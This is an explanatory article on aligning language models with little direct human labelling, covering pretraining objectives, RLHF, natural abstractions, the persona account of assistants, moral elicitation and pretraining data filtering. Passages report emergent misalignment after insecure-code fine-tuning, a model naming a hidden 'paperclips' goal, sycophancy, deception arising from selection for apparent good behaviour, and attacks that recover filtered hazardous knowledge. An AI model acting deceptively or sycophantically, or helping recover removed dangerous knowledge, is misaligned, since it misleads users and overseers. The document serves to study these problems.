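# Aligning AI systems that are trained without direct human supervision

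## What does it mean to train a system without direct human supervision?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and give a probability for each piece of text that might come next. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them a little at a time to improve the outputs by some measure. No person sees the outputs during most of this training. Instead, a program compares the model's prediction with the word that came next in a document, runs the code the model wrote, or has another model grade the output.

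A system is trained without direct human supervision when no person labels, ranks or corrects the individual outputs it learns from. People still supervise the training indirectly. They pick the documents, decide what counts as improvement, and look at the finished model before they release it.

A system is aligned to the extent that it acts as people intend. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) uses roughly this definition when it calls for methods that keep models acting "in accordance with human intent". Alignment is separate from ability. A programmer who asks a model to stop some tests from failing wants working code, but a very able model might write code that recognises the tests and passes only those. The definition leaves open whose intentions count and whether following them is enough. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues,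 2026), in which the company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, also asks for good values and rejects blind obedience, even to Anthropic. In experiments, researchers usually reduce alignment to a score. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) gave a model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

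### The stages of training

Few developers publish everything that goes into a model. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 family, which makes it a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the data, the order of the training stages and how long each took.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model trains on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) from web pages, academic papers and code, and learns to predict each token from those before it. Midtraining continues the same task on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material: mathematics, code, questions with answers, and some examples of worked reasoning and instruction-following included to prepare the model for later stages. The model then trains on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents to learn to handle long inputs.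 The result is a base model, which continues text well but has not been trained as an assistant.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate phase that is shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe it as a bridge between pretraining and what follows. The amount of text used in each phase also varies widely between models. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.2 trillion tokens for one midtraining phase and 660 billion for fine-tuning, so that model's fine-tuning used more than six times as much text as Olmo 3's midtraining.

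Everything after this is post-training. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the first stage was fine-tuning on about 2.3 million example conversations, in which the model learned to produce the assistant's side. Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of those answers. The developers then trained the model on 200,000 preference pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to one prompt, to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. No person ranked these pairs. The developers took the "better" answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the "worse" one from a model of the same series with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model reasons better. By this point, imitating the larger model's answers alone made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the contrast between the two answers still helped. The last stage was reinforcement learning on roughly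 100,000 prompts, where a program checked the answer or a language model graded it.

Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to pretraining, midtraining and training on long documents, and 9 to post-training. This split is not fixed, since the team later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on a smaller set of machines and the model was still improving.

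### The next-token loss

Pretraining adjusts the parameters to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The logarithm of a probability is negative or zero, so the minus sign turns it into a penalty. The penalty is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

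Take the sentence "She told the truth", count each word as one token, and suppose the model gives "She" a probability of 0.02 as an opening word, "told" 0.05 after "She", "the" 0.10 after that, and "truth" 0.20 at the end. These are invented numbers, but not absurd ones. With natural logarithms,

$$L = -\ln 0.02 - \ln 0.05 - \ln 0.10 - \ln 0.20 = 3.91 + 3.00 + 2.30 + 1.61 = 10.82.$$

An update that raises the probability of "truth" from 0.20 to 0.40 lowers the last term to 0.92 and the total loss to 10.13. If the document had instead read "She told a lie", with probabilities of 0.10 for "a" and 0.20 for "lie", the loss would again be 10.82, and the update would make "lie" more probable in the same way. The formula uses only the document's tokens and the model's probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether a sentence is true or kind, or whether anyone would want an assistant to say it.

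The same is true when the model wrote the text itself. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) divides this sum by the number of tokens to measure how improbable an answer is under the model that produced it, and warns that an answer with a low value can still be wrong. Anything a base model learns about human wishes comes from documents that people wrote and other people chose to include in the training data.

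### Kinds of training signal

In supervised learning, every input comes with a target from outside the data, such as the label "cat" for a photograph. In self-supervised learning, the target comes from the data itself, as in pretraining, where a model learns to predict the next word of a document. Unsupervised learning, in the textbook sense, has no targets and is used to find structure in data, for example by grouping similar documents. The meaning of "unsupervised" has shifted in recent work on language models. Wen and colleagues call their method unsupervised because the model trains on labels it generated itself, without correct labels from an outside source.

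Reinforcement learning gives the model a score in place of a target. The model produces an answer $a$ to a question $q$, some procedure returns a reward $R(q, a)$, and the update makes answers with above-average rewards more probable, so as to raise the expected reward

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(q, a)].$$

Here, $R$ can come from any source, such as a person's opinion, a program that compares the answer with a known solution, or the model's own confidence.

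These names describe the form of the training signal and don't reliably indicate whether a person supplied it. "Supervised fine-tuning" on Olmo 3's conversations is supervised in the technical sense, but the signal came mostly from another model. It even uses the next-token loss, applied only to the assistant's words.

Most of the other methods try to replace or supplement reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $r$, so that the difference between two scores predicts the human choice. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, so if A scores 2 points higher, about 88% would choose it. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model towards high-scoring answers,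 usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. With the reward model, developers can grade any number of new answers using a limited set of human judgements. The reward model is also the method's weak point, because its score only approximates human judgement, and training can find answers that score well but that people would dislike.

### Where human judgement can still enter

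People can influence a model through the data, the objective, a written specification, the labels, and checks on the result. If they give up one of these, they can still use the other four.

The choice of training data can strongly affect a model's behaviour even when nobody reviews or edits its outputs. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text. Their base model's share of misaligned choices on one set of scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. Every project involves smaller decisions of this kind. For example, the filters for Olmo 3's fine-tuning data removed examples whose reasoning reflected too many "Chinese political values", a judgement about values made through data cleaning.

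The objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases. Someone has to choose it, down to details such as which tokens count towards the loss. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that scores on a test of real programming tasks fell by about 10 points when the loss included the replies that software tools send back to a model as well as the model's own words, so the replies were left out.

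A written specification describes in ordinary language how the model should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the best-known example. *Claude's new constitution* reports that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, both of which can be used to train later Claude models. Human judgement goes into writing the document, and a model applies it to each example. This process is unreliable. Askell and colleagues call their training methods "imperfect and imprecise" and expect some of Claude's behaviour not to fit the document.

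Labels are judgements attached to single examples, such as a demonstration, a ranking or a correct answer. They can also come from less obvious sources. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions the feedback that users send with thumbs buttons. Automatic grading can still depend on human labels. Yang and colleagues class a mathematics problem with a stored solution as human supervision of that example, even when a program compares the answers, because every new problem needs a new solution.

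People can check a model after training or between rounds of it. The Olmo 3 team chose among versions of its model partly by asking each one a set of informal "vibe-test" questions. An early method for training Claude's character used only text from Claude itself, but it still relied on researchers "closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior" (Anthropic, quoted in Willison 2024). AI models can also help with the checks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios that Tice and colleagues used to measure misalignment.

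The main families of methods keep different parts of this list.

| Family | Data | Objective | Written specification | Labels | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People choose prompts | People choose the form of the reward model and the penalty | Optional, as instructions to labellers | People rank answers | Human review and tests |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | People choose problems | People write the checking program | Not needed | Stored solutions or tests, often from people | Tests with known answers |
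| Changing the pretraining text | The main lever | Next-token loss, unchanged | Optional, as a brief for synthetic documents | None at this stage | Tests of behaviour |
| Unsupervised elicitation (the model labels examples using a concept it already holds) | People choose unlabelled examples | People design a score for how well the labels fit together | A one-sentence description of the task | The model writes them | Comparison with trusted labels |
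| AI feedback | People choose prompts | Much as in RLHF | The main lever, often a constitution | A model ranks answers | People check how the model reads the document |
| Unsupervised reinforcement learning (the reward comes from the model's own outputs or confidence) | People choose prompts | The main lever: which internal signal counts as reward | Usually none | None | Tests with known answers |

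Labels are the only human input that comes close to disappearing. Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels. The first uses a human judgement for every example, the second uses reusable graders, and the third uses rewards that need no human grader. At the fourth level, systems also generate their own tasks, and at the fifth, the model, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. Yang and colleagues keep a place for human intent, safety constraints and independent oversight even at the fifth level. They also find a new kind of error at each successive level. For example, a reward based on agreement among a model's answers can reinforce a mistake that all the answers share.

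### The case for reducing human labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Meta's Llama 2 chat models needed nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million human preference judgements, according to figures cited by Wen and colleagues. Harder and longer tasks cost more to label. Yang and colleagues note that reference answers are costly in expert fields, and that judging gets harder as models reason at greater length and act over more steps. Olmo 3's longest reasoning traces run to about 32,000 tokens, or perhaps 24,000 words, which would take a person about an hour and a half to read. Wen and colleagues trained an assistant on 250,000 attempts at tasks, and a person who spent one minute on each would need about two years of full-time work. A reward model removes most of this work. But it learns human preferences only from the answers people judged, and as the language model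 changes, it produces answers unlike those, so developers have to keep collecting labels if they want the scores to stay trustworthy.

The other argument is that people cannot judge work beyond their own ability, whatever the budget. Wen and colleagues showed five annotators pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The annotators were right 60% of the time on the test examples, where guessing gives 50%. A language model that learned the task from correct labels reached about 80%. On the training examples, the annotators were right only 53.8% of the time, so a model trained on their labels would have learned mostly from noise. The task is odd and narrow, and five annotators are not many, so the result shows that such gaps exist but gives little evidence of how common they are in work that matters. Yang and colleagues expect the problem to arise more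 widely, because evaluators may need a model's help to find errors as tasks approach or exceed the level of experts.

The two arguments lead to different solutions. If the only problem with human labels is their cost, a cheaper imitation of human judgement is enough, and people can check a sample of its output. If people cannot tell good work from bad, neither their labels nor their checks are reliable. In the blog experiment, the researchers could score everyone only because the bloggers had stated their own gender. A task that nobody can judge may have no such answer key, which would also make it hard to test a method that doesn't use human labels.

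## Does learning to predict human text give a model human values?

People write constantly about what they want, fear, admire and regret, and a model that predicts their text well has to learn a good deal about these things. If a base model already has an accurate concept of what people value, developers might need only enough labels to get the model to use that concept, far fewer than they would need to teach it.

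### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* (2020), by alignment researcher John Wentworth, is the best-known statement of this hope. Wentworth asked what would happen if deep learning kept improving and researchers stuck with whatever seemed to work. He gave the resulting AI about a 10% chance of being aligned.

The argument begins with an imaginary model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere, just as they are in the people. But nobody could use it to tell a machine what people value, because nothing in it marks which patterns of molecules are the values. A model can therefore predict people well, and so contain information about their values, without showing us how to find that information.

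Researchers who look inside neural networks trained for prediction often find a single neuron, or a single direction in the network's internal activity, that responds to trees, even though a molecular simulation of a forest has no part labelled "tree". Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, meaning a summary of whatever information about a thing still matters far away from it. Noise soon swamps the effects of one molecule's position in the trunk, but the tree's species and height remain useful for predicting the birds, the shade and the neighbouring trees. A network of limited size cannot track every detail, so storing such summaries helps it predict. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different minds and machines will settle on roughly the same summaries if they learn about the same world. Wentworth thought it about 70% likely that networks trained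 for prediction would also end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

The last step is to add a little supervision. Labels are only a proxy for what people want. If the raters like confident answers, their labels reward confidence. A learner that starts from scratch might fit the raters' habits, while one that starts from a pretrained model can score well by using the concept of human values it already has. Wentworth hopes training would stop at that point, which requires labels good enough to single out the concept but too noisy for the model to learn the raters' habits. He concedes that no such labels may exist. He gave this step a 10–20% chance, assuming the simple internal form exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives 7–14%, hence his overall figure. He roughly halved that figure for the long run, in which aligned systems would have to design aligned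 successors.

A ready-made concept would reduce the number of labels needed. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so picking one rule out of $2^k$ equally likely candidates takes at least $k$ labels. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule for what people want takes 100,000 bits to write down from scratch, but only 50 bits in terms of concepts the model already has. The minimum then falls from 100,000 labels to 50, and those 50 must still distinguish the right rule from others that are just as short.

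Wentworth later distinguished between human values and their *inputs*, which he said nearly everyone he had discussed the essay with had failed to do. He was confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people, and don't care about arbitrary collections of atoms. His earlier 70% estimate had covered both this claim and the hypothesis itself, and he raised it to at least 85%. He was much less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, because they vary across cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. This weakens the argument considerably, because a model could have excellent concepts of "forest", "farm" and "hunger" that don't settle whether a village should clear the forest.

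### When concepts are guaranteed to match

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out exact conditions under which one agent's concept must translate into another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable $\Lambda$ has to account for the whole connection between the two sets, so that once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$:

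$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be computable from Bob's, whichever variable he uses, exactly when it can be computed from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. It must be computable from each because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable. They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent, and the result still holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

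The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Any large portion of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and once that is known, the molecules in one portion give no more information about those in another. The bias of a loaded die fails the test if the observations are two sets of only ten rolls each. The bias explains everything the two sets have in common, but ten rolls are too few to work it out.

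Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. If $X_1$ were the writings of one society and $X_2$ those of another, "human values" would be a natural latent only if the same values could be inferred from either society's writings alone, and if those values explained everything else the two had in common. Neither condition seems likely to hold for values as a whole, though a narrower concept such as "injury" has a better chance of meeting both.

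Whether real networks converge is an empirical question that researchers still dispute. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024) holds that increasingly capable models come to represent the world in a common way. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks score as more similar partly because of their size. After a correction for this, most of the apparent agreement in overall structure disappeared, though models still agreed on which items are each other's nearest neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied that the correction itself can remove real agreement. These studies compare networks with one another, so even full convergence wouldn't show that the shared concepts are the human ones.

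### Knowing what people value and acting on it

A successful fraudster knows what the victim values, and a base model needs the same kind of knowledge to predict unkind behaviour. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued the story with David facing a dilemma and then writing a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent friendship, ambition and guilt, but nothing in the task favoured David acting as a friend over acting as a rival.

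Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model trained on plenty of English and plenty of Klingon, with no text in both languages and no bilingual speakers. The model becomes fluent in both. In some sense it probably has what it needs to translate, since it can interpret a Klingon sentence well enough to continue it and can express the same idea in English. But the next-token loss rewarded it only for continuing Klingon with Klingon and English with English, not for translating faithfully.

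Human feedback can't easily supply the missing signal. A rater who doesn't know Klingon can't tell which of two English translations is better, and may find a fluent wrong one more convincing than an awkward right one. Having two models debate the translation works little better. If one claims that a word means "great success" and the other "minor success", the evidence is a faint pattern across thousands of sentences that the rater can't read. A base model asked for a translation predicts what a human author would have written, so at best it reproduces what human scholars of Klingon would conclude. Christiano found existing methods for learning translation from unpaired text impressive, but saw no reason to think they draw on everything the model knows, and they don't carry over to other kinds of knowledge.

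Christiano tentatively proposes training a helper model to explain Klingon phrases to a person, and rewarding the helper when the person then predicts the next Klingon word correctly. The same person could later use the helper to judge translations. However, the helper could earn the reward by giving the person the next word without explaining anything. Christiano calls the plan a vague hope because it depends on some way of favouring honest explanations over disguised copies of the predictor.

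He calls knowledge of this kind inaccessible information. The model has it, but nobody can check the answers, so nobody can simply train the model to report it. Examples could include a model's judgement of whether a business plan will make money, or whether people would endorse a policy after living with it for twenty years. If Wentworth's argument works, the model contains such judgements, but extracting them and getting the system to act on them requires a further signal.

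### The assistant as a character

The persona selection model is an account of how post-training turns a predictor into something that acts. A persona is a real or fictional character, with steady values and style, that a model has learned to imitate from text. On this account, a model learns many personas in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic credit the idea to several earlier writers.

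In its formal statement, the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. If $c$ is a possible character and the example has the Assistant giving answer $y$ to input $x$, then roughly

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c).$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious and 99% to it being competent and honest. A malicious programmer would slip a security flaw into a piece of code half the time, and an honest one would include a flaw 1% of the time. A single example of flawed code then raises the probability of the malicious character to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would have supplied it, so the probabilities wouldn't change.

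Experiments show the same pattern. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, but this effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code. A model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names may answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, and say there are 38 American states. However, Marks and colleagues don't take the formula literally. They think the evidence doesn't quite support the view that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

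If the account is right, the ingredients of the Assistant's character should be present before post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them in 17 snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 taken during pretraining. At each snapshot they had the model write as a character with some trait, such as evil, and as one with the opposite trait. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity in the second case from its average in the first. The result is a direction that strengthens the trait when added to the model's activity as it writes. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early snapshots still worked on the finished assistant. Evil was near full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. These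 results are decent support for Wentworth's expectation that character traits can have a simple internal form. However, the study covered only four traits, and a direction that makes a model sound evil is far from a full account of what people value.

On this view, the Assistant gets its values from whatever speakers the model drew on to build it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that the result may be a patchwork of existing behaviours that includes values nobody intended. The model's sources include fiction about AI. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips", the stock goal of a runaway AI in thought experiments. They find it very implausible that Claude's post-training would have rewarded that answer.

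They leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. In one test they began a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and let the model write the rest, including the result of the flip. The tasks were a probability puzzle and a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", which led to the puzzle, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants the finished model favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model stayed near even odds. In a pure simulator, the Assistant's preferences should not affect a coin flip in someone else's message. *Story Imprinting* (2026) raises a different difficulty. After fine-tuning only on third-person stories about human characters, assistants took on traits of the characters they resembled, although the stories give no direct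 evidence about who the Assistant is.

### Moral judgement in base models

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tests whether base models hold moral concepts that can be drawn out without human labels. It uses Wen and colleagues' Internal Coherence Maximization, in which a model labels a set of examples so that the labels fit together. The four base models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B.

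The first test used 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowd judgements on questions such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. With ordinary prompting, the smallest Llama did barely better than chance. For every model, labels from the coherence method agreed with the crowd at least 81% of the time. They agreed more often than the chat versions of the same models did, and at least as often as models fine-tuned on human labels.

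The second test took 1,024 items from each of four parts of ETHICS, a set of short moral scenarios.

| Type of judgement | Model | Ordinary prompting | Coherence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

Scores for judgements about duty and justice fell in between, rising from about 58% to 80% in the smaller Llama. The utilitarian items ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, for example an afternoon of hide-and-seek that made a little brother giggle or one that tired him out enough to nap. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Many of the pairs also describe experiences that are almost equally pleasant.

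These results are good evidence that base models contain more moral knowledge than ordinary prompting brings out. The models only marked claims true or false, though, so the results aren't evidence of how they would act. The scores may also be somewhat inflated, because pretraining may have included some of the test items along with their verdicts. Some of the longer ETHICS scenarios came from a popular Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the whole data set was public years before these models appeared.

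### Whose values does the text contain?

The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes scenarios on which they disagreed. The Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of what its participants thought and don't claim that the participants were right. A high score on either therefore shows that a model can reproduce the majority view of a particular group on fairly easy questions.

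Different base models also lean towards different values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across 27 such positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. The pattern reversed on 27 negative prompts, such as one asking for the worst thing ever. The underlying pretrained models differed in the same way.

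To test whether training on human preferences could remove this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Closing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and even then a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two. One-word answers are a crude measure of values, but in this test the reward model, which is the part of RLHF meant to represent human judgement, also kept some of the base model's leanings.

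Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that post-training plays a larger role. They asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on contested topics at many points during post-training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. On immigration, a small Llama's share of neutral answers rose by 0.38 after training on real chatbot conversations, while the same model became more supportive after training on synthetic instructions. Later preference training usually changed the answers less, because the better and worse answers in standard data sets express similar values. There were exceptions, such as one method that raised the supportive share on climate change by 0.27.

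The two findings are compatible. Bhatia and colleagues measured stated positions, which a few thousand examples can shift, and they didn't study pretraining. Christian and colleagues measured a leaning that persists through training that doesn't target it. Both findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that prediction gives a model *the* values of humanity, since the outcome depends on which base model and fine-tuning data a developer chooses.

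### Predicting approval instead of what is good

Labels record what raters approved of, which most of the time is also what is good for people. The concept "what people approve of" therefore fits the labels as well as "what is good for people", and fits better whenever raters make a mistake. Pretraining supplies both concepts. One of the four directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced was sycophancy, or agreeing with the user whether or not the user is right. Wentworth hoped that noise would keep the learner from distinguishing the two concepts. But errors that many raters share aren't random noise, and more labels with the same errors make approval the better fit.

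Wentworth expected the main failure to come from developers trying various training objectives and keeping the systems that seem to behave well. This selects for seeming to behave well, which can produce deception without any intent to deceive. His scenario includes nothing that would detect it.

A test by Alizadeh and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell what a model is predicting. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people and counted an error whenever a model denied that a group had a right. Base models erred on 12% of the statements, chat models on 10% and the coherence method on 4%. Errors were much rarer for statements that a group *should have* a right than for statements that it *has* one, and they conclude that models have learned people's aspirations against bias. But in many countries some groups don't have some of these rights, so a model that answers "false" may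 be describing the world accurately, and the test can't distinguish that from prejudice.

### Unfamiliar situations

The guarantee in *Natural Latents* applies to agents who already agree in their predictions about the observations. It doesn't cover circumstances outside that agreement, where two concepts that had always applied to the same cases may no longer do so. Wentworth expects concepts of *things* to carry over fairly well. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but they recognise it as a distinct thing when they first see it, and he thinks AI systems will mostly form concepts that people could learn in the same way. Recognising a new thing doesn't settle what to do about it, though. People often agree on what a new technology is but argue for decades about whether to allow it, and the text written during that time contains their arguments but no settled answer.

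An AI system's circumstances are already unfamiliar in this sense. Marks and colleagues list traits they would like an assistant to have that human and fictional characters seldom show, such as ease with being switched off or modified, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. A model that predicts what a decent person would do here has few examples to draw on, because no decent person has been in that position. The researchers also expect that much more reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no character in the text. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, starting from random parameters and without human examples. However, as of early 2026, after a year in which post-training had grown substantially, Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona account getting worse at predicting what assistants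 do.

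## Can a model be aligned by changing the text it is pretrained on?

If an assistant draws its character from the speakers in its pretraining text, developers may be able to improve that character by editing the text. Suppose the data include a forum thread in which someone asks how to ruin a neighbour's garden and gets good instructions. A developer who doesn't want the model to give such advice has four options. The first is to remove the thread, so that the model is never trained to predict it. The second is to put a label such as "bad" in front of the thread. The model still learns the instructions, but as text that follows the "bad" label, and the developer later prompts it with a "good" label instead. The third is to rewrite the thread as, say, an article about how feuds between neighbours escalate. A lighter version keeps the thread and inserts a comment on it, which the model also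 learns to predict. The fourth is to keep the thread unchanged and add new ones in which someone is asked the same question and talks the person out of it.

Removing text from the pretraining data leaves the model with less information. Much of the evidence depends on whether the missing information was useful only for causing harm.

### Marking text as good or bad

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared several of these options at a small scale. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens, with three aims: to avoid offensive language, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the language's style guide. For each aim, a program gave every sentence or line of code a score $R$, which was higher for better text. For offensive language, the program was a classifier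 trained on labelled comments, so human judgement entered through the classifier and nobody had to read the training documents.

The researchers tried five ways of using the scores:

- Filtering drops every document whose average score falls below a threshold, and repeats the remaining documents to fill the gap.
- Conditional training puts a "good" mark before each segment that reaches a threshold and a "bad" mark before each of the others.
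- Unlikelihood training raises the probability of good segments as usual, but lowers the probability of each token in bad ones.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's term in the loss by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how much the score matters. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a sentence with a score of −0.9 counts about 0.17 times as much as one with a score of 0.
- Advantage-weighted regression does much the same, but first subtracts the score that the model itself expected at that point.

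In conditional training, the model learns the marks $c^i$ along with the segments $x^i$, so the loss for a document is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(c^i, x^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}),$$

where $<i$ stands for everything earlier in the document. To use the model, the developer starts it off with the "good" mark.

Conditional training gave the best results overall. It reduced the average offensiveness of the model's text from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011, on the classifier's scale from 0 to 1. The model also did about as well as an ordinary one on tests of language understanding. Filtering came first or second on every aim but weakened the model noticeably on two of the three. Unlikelihood training worked well only for offensive language, and the two weighting methods barely helped.

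Korbak and colleagues also pretrained models in the ordinary way and introduced the scores only for the last half or the last tenth of training. For personal information, conditional training from the start scored 0.0013 (lower is better), against 0.0018 for the last half and 0.0023 for the last tenth. The gap was wider when another language model wrote prompts designed to draw out personal information. That attacker needed ten rounds of improving its prompts to do as much damage to the model trained with marks throughout as it did to a late-trained model in one round. The damage was still growing after ten rounds, so marking the text from the start only slowed the attack.

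The same programs scored both the training text and the results, so an offensive sentence that the classifier missed would have counted as good both times. All three aims also concern features that a program can spot in one sentence or line, which isn't true of deception, for example.

### Removing documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text from the pretraining data to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Developers can't supervise what happens to these models after release, and further training had undone earlier post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps.

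Their filter has two stages. The first flags documents that contain enough key terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier can then read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the data. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers preferred to remove too much, so they discarded every flagged pretraining document and used the classifier only for the midtraining data of one version.

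The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. On the stricter of two biology tests, in which a model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material with 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. This worked far less well on the filtered models than on models with post-training safeguards. Training for longer would be inexpensive, but an attacker would also need good data. Building the biology collection used here, along with its tests, cost its creators over $200,000.

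Filtered models still answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so a model with a search tool could look up the information that filtering had removed. They also tried training on false information, by having Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors. This was no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

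The filter could also be more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 paper, reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off than removing whole documents, and that token removal is more effective in larger models. The paper's classifier still flags text for being *about* a dangerous subject, which is only a rough guide to whether the text makes a model better at doing something dangerous.

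Facts are probably the easiest thing to remove from a model by filtering its pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, needs no precise knowledge. They suspect this is why filtering worked for biology but not for toxic text.

A model can recover even facts that were filtered out if enough related material remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an artificial world of drugs and their effects. The text might state that drug A lowers blood pressure, that drug A is a way to lower blood pressure, and that drug B causes heart failure. The only forbidden knowledge is the reverse of the last statement, that drug B is a way to cause heart failure. The researchers removed all such statements and trained a small model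 on the rest. The model learned from the harmless examples how to reverse a statement. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the model named a harmful drug 31% of the time, and 43% of the time after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

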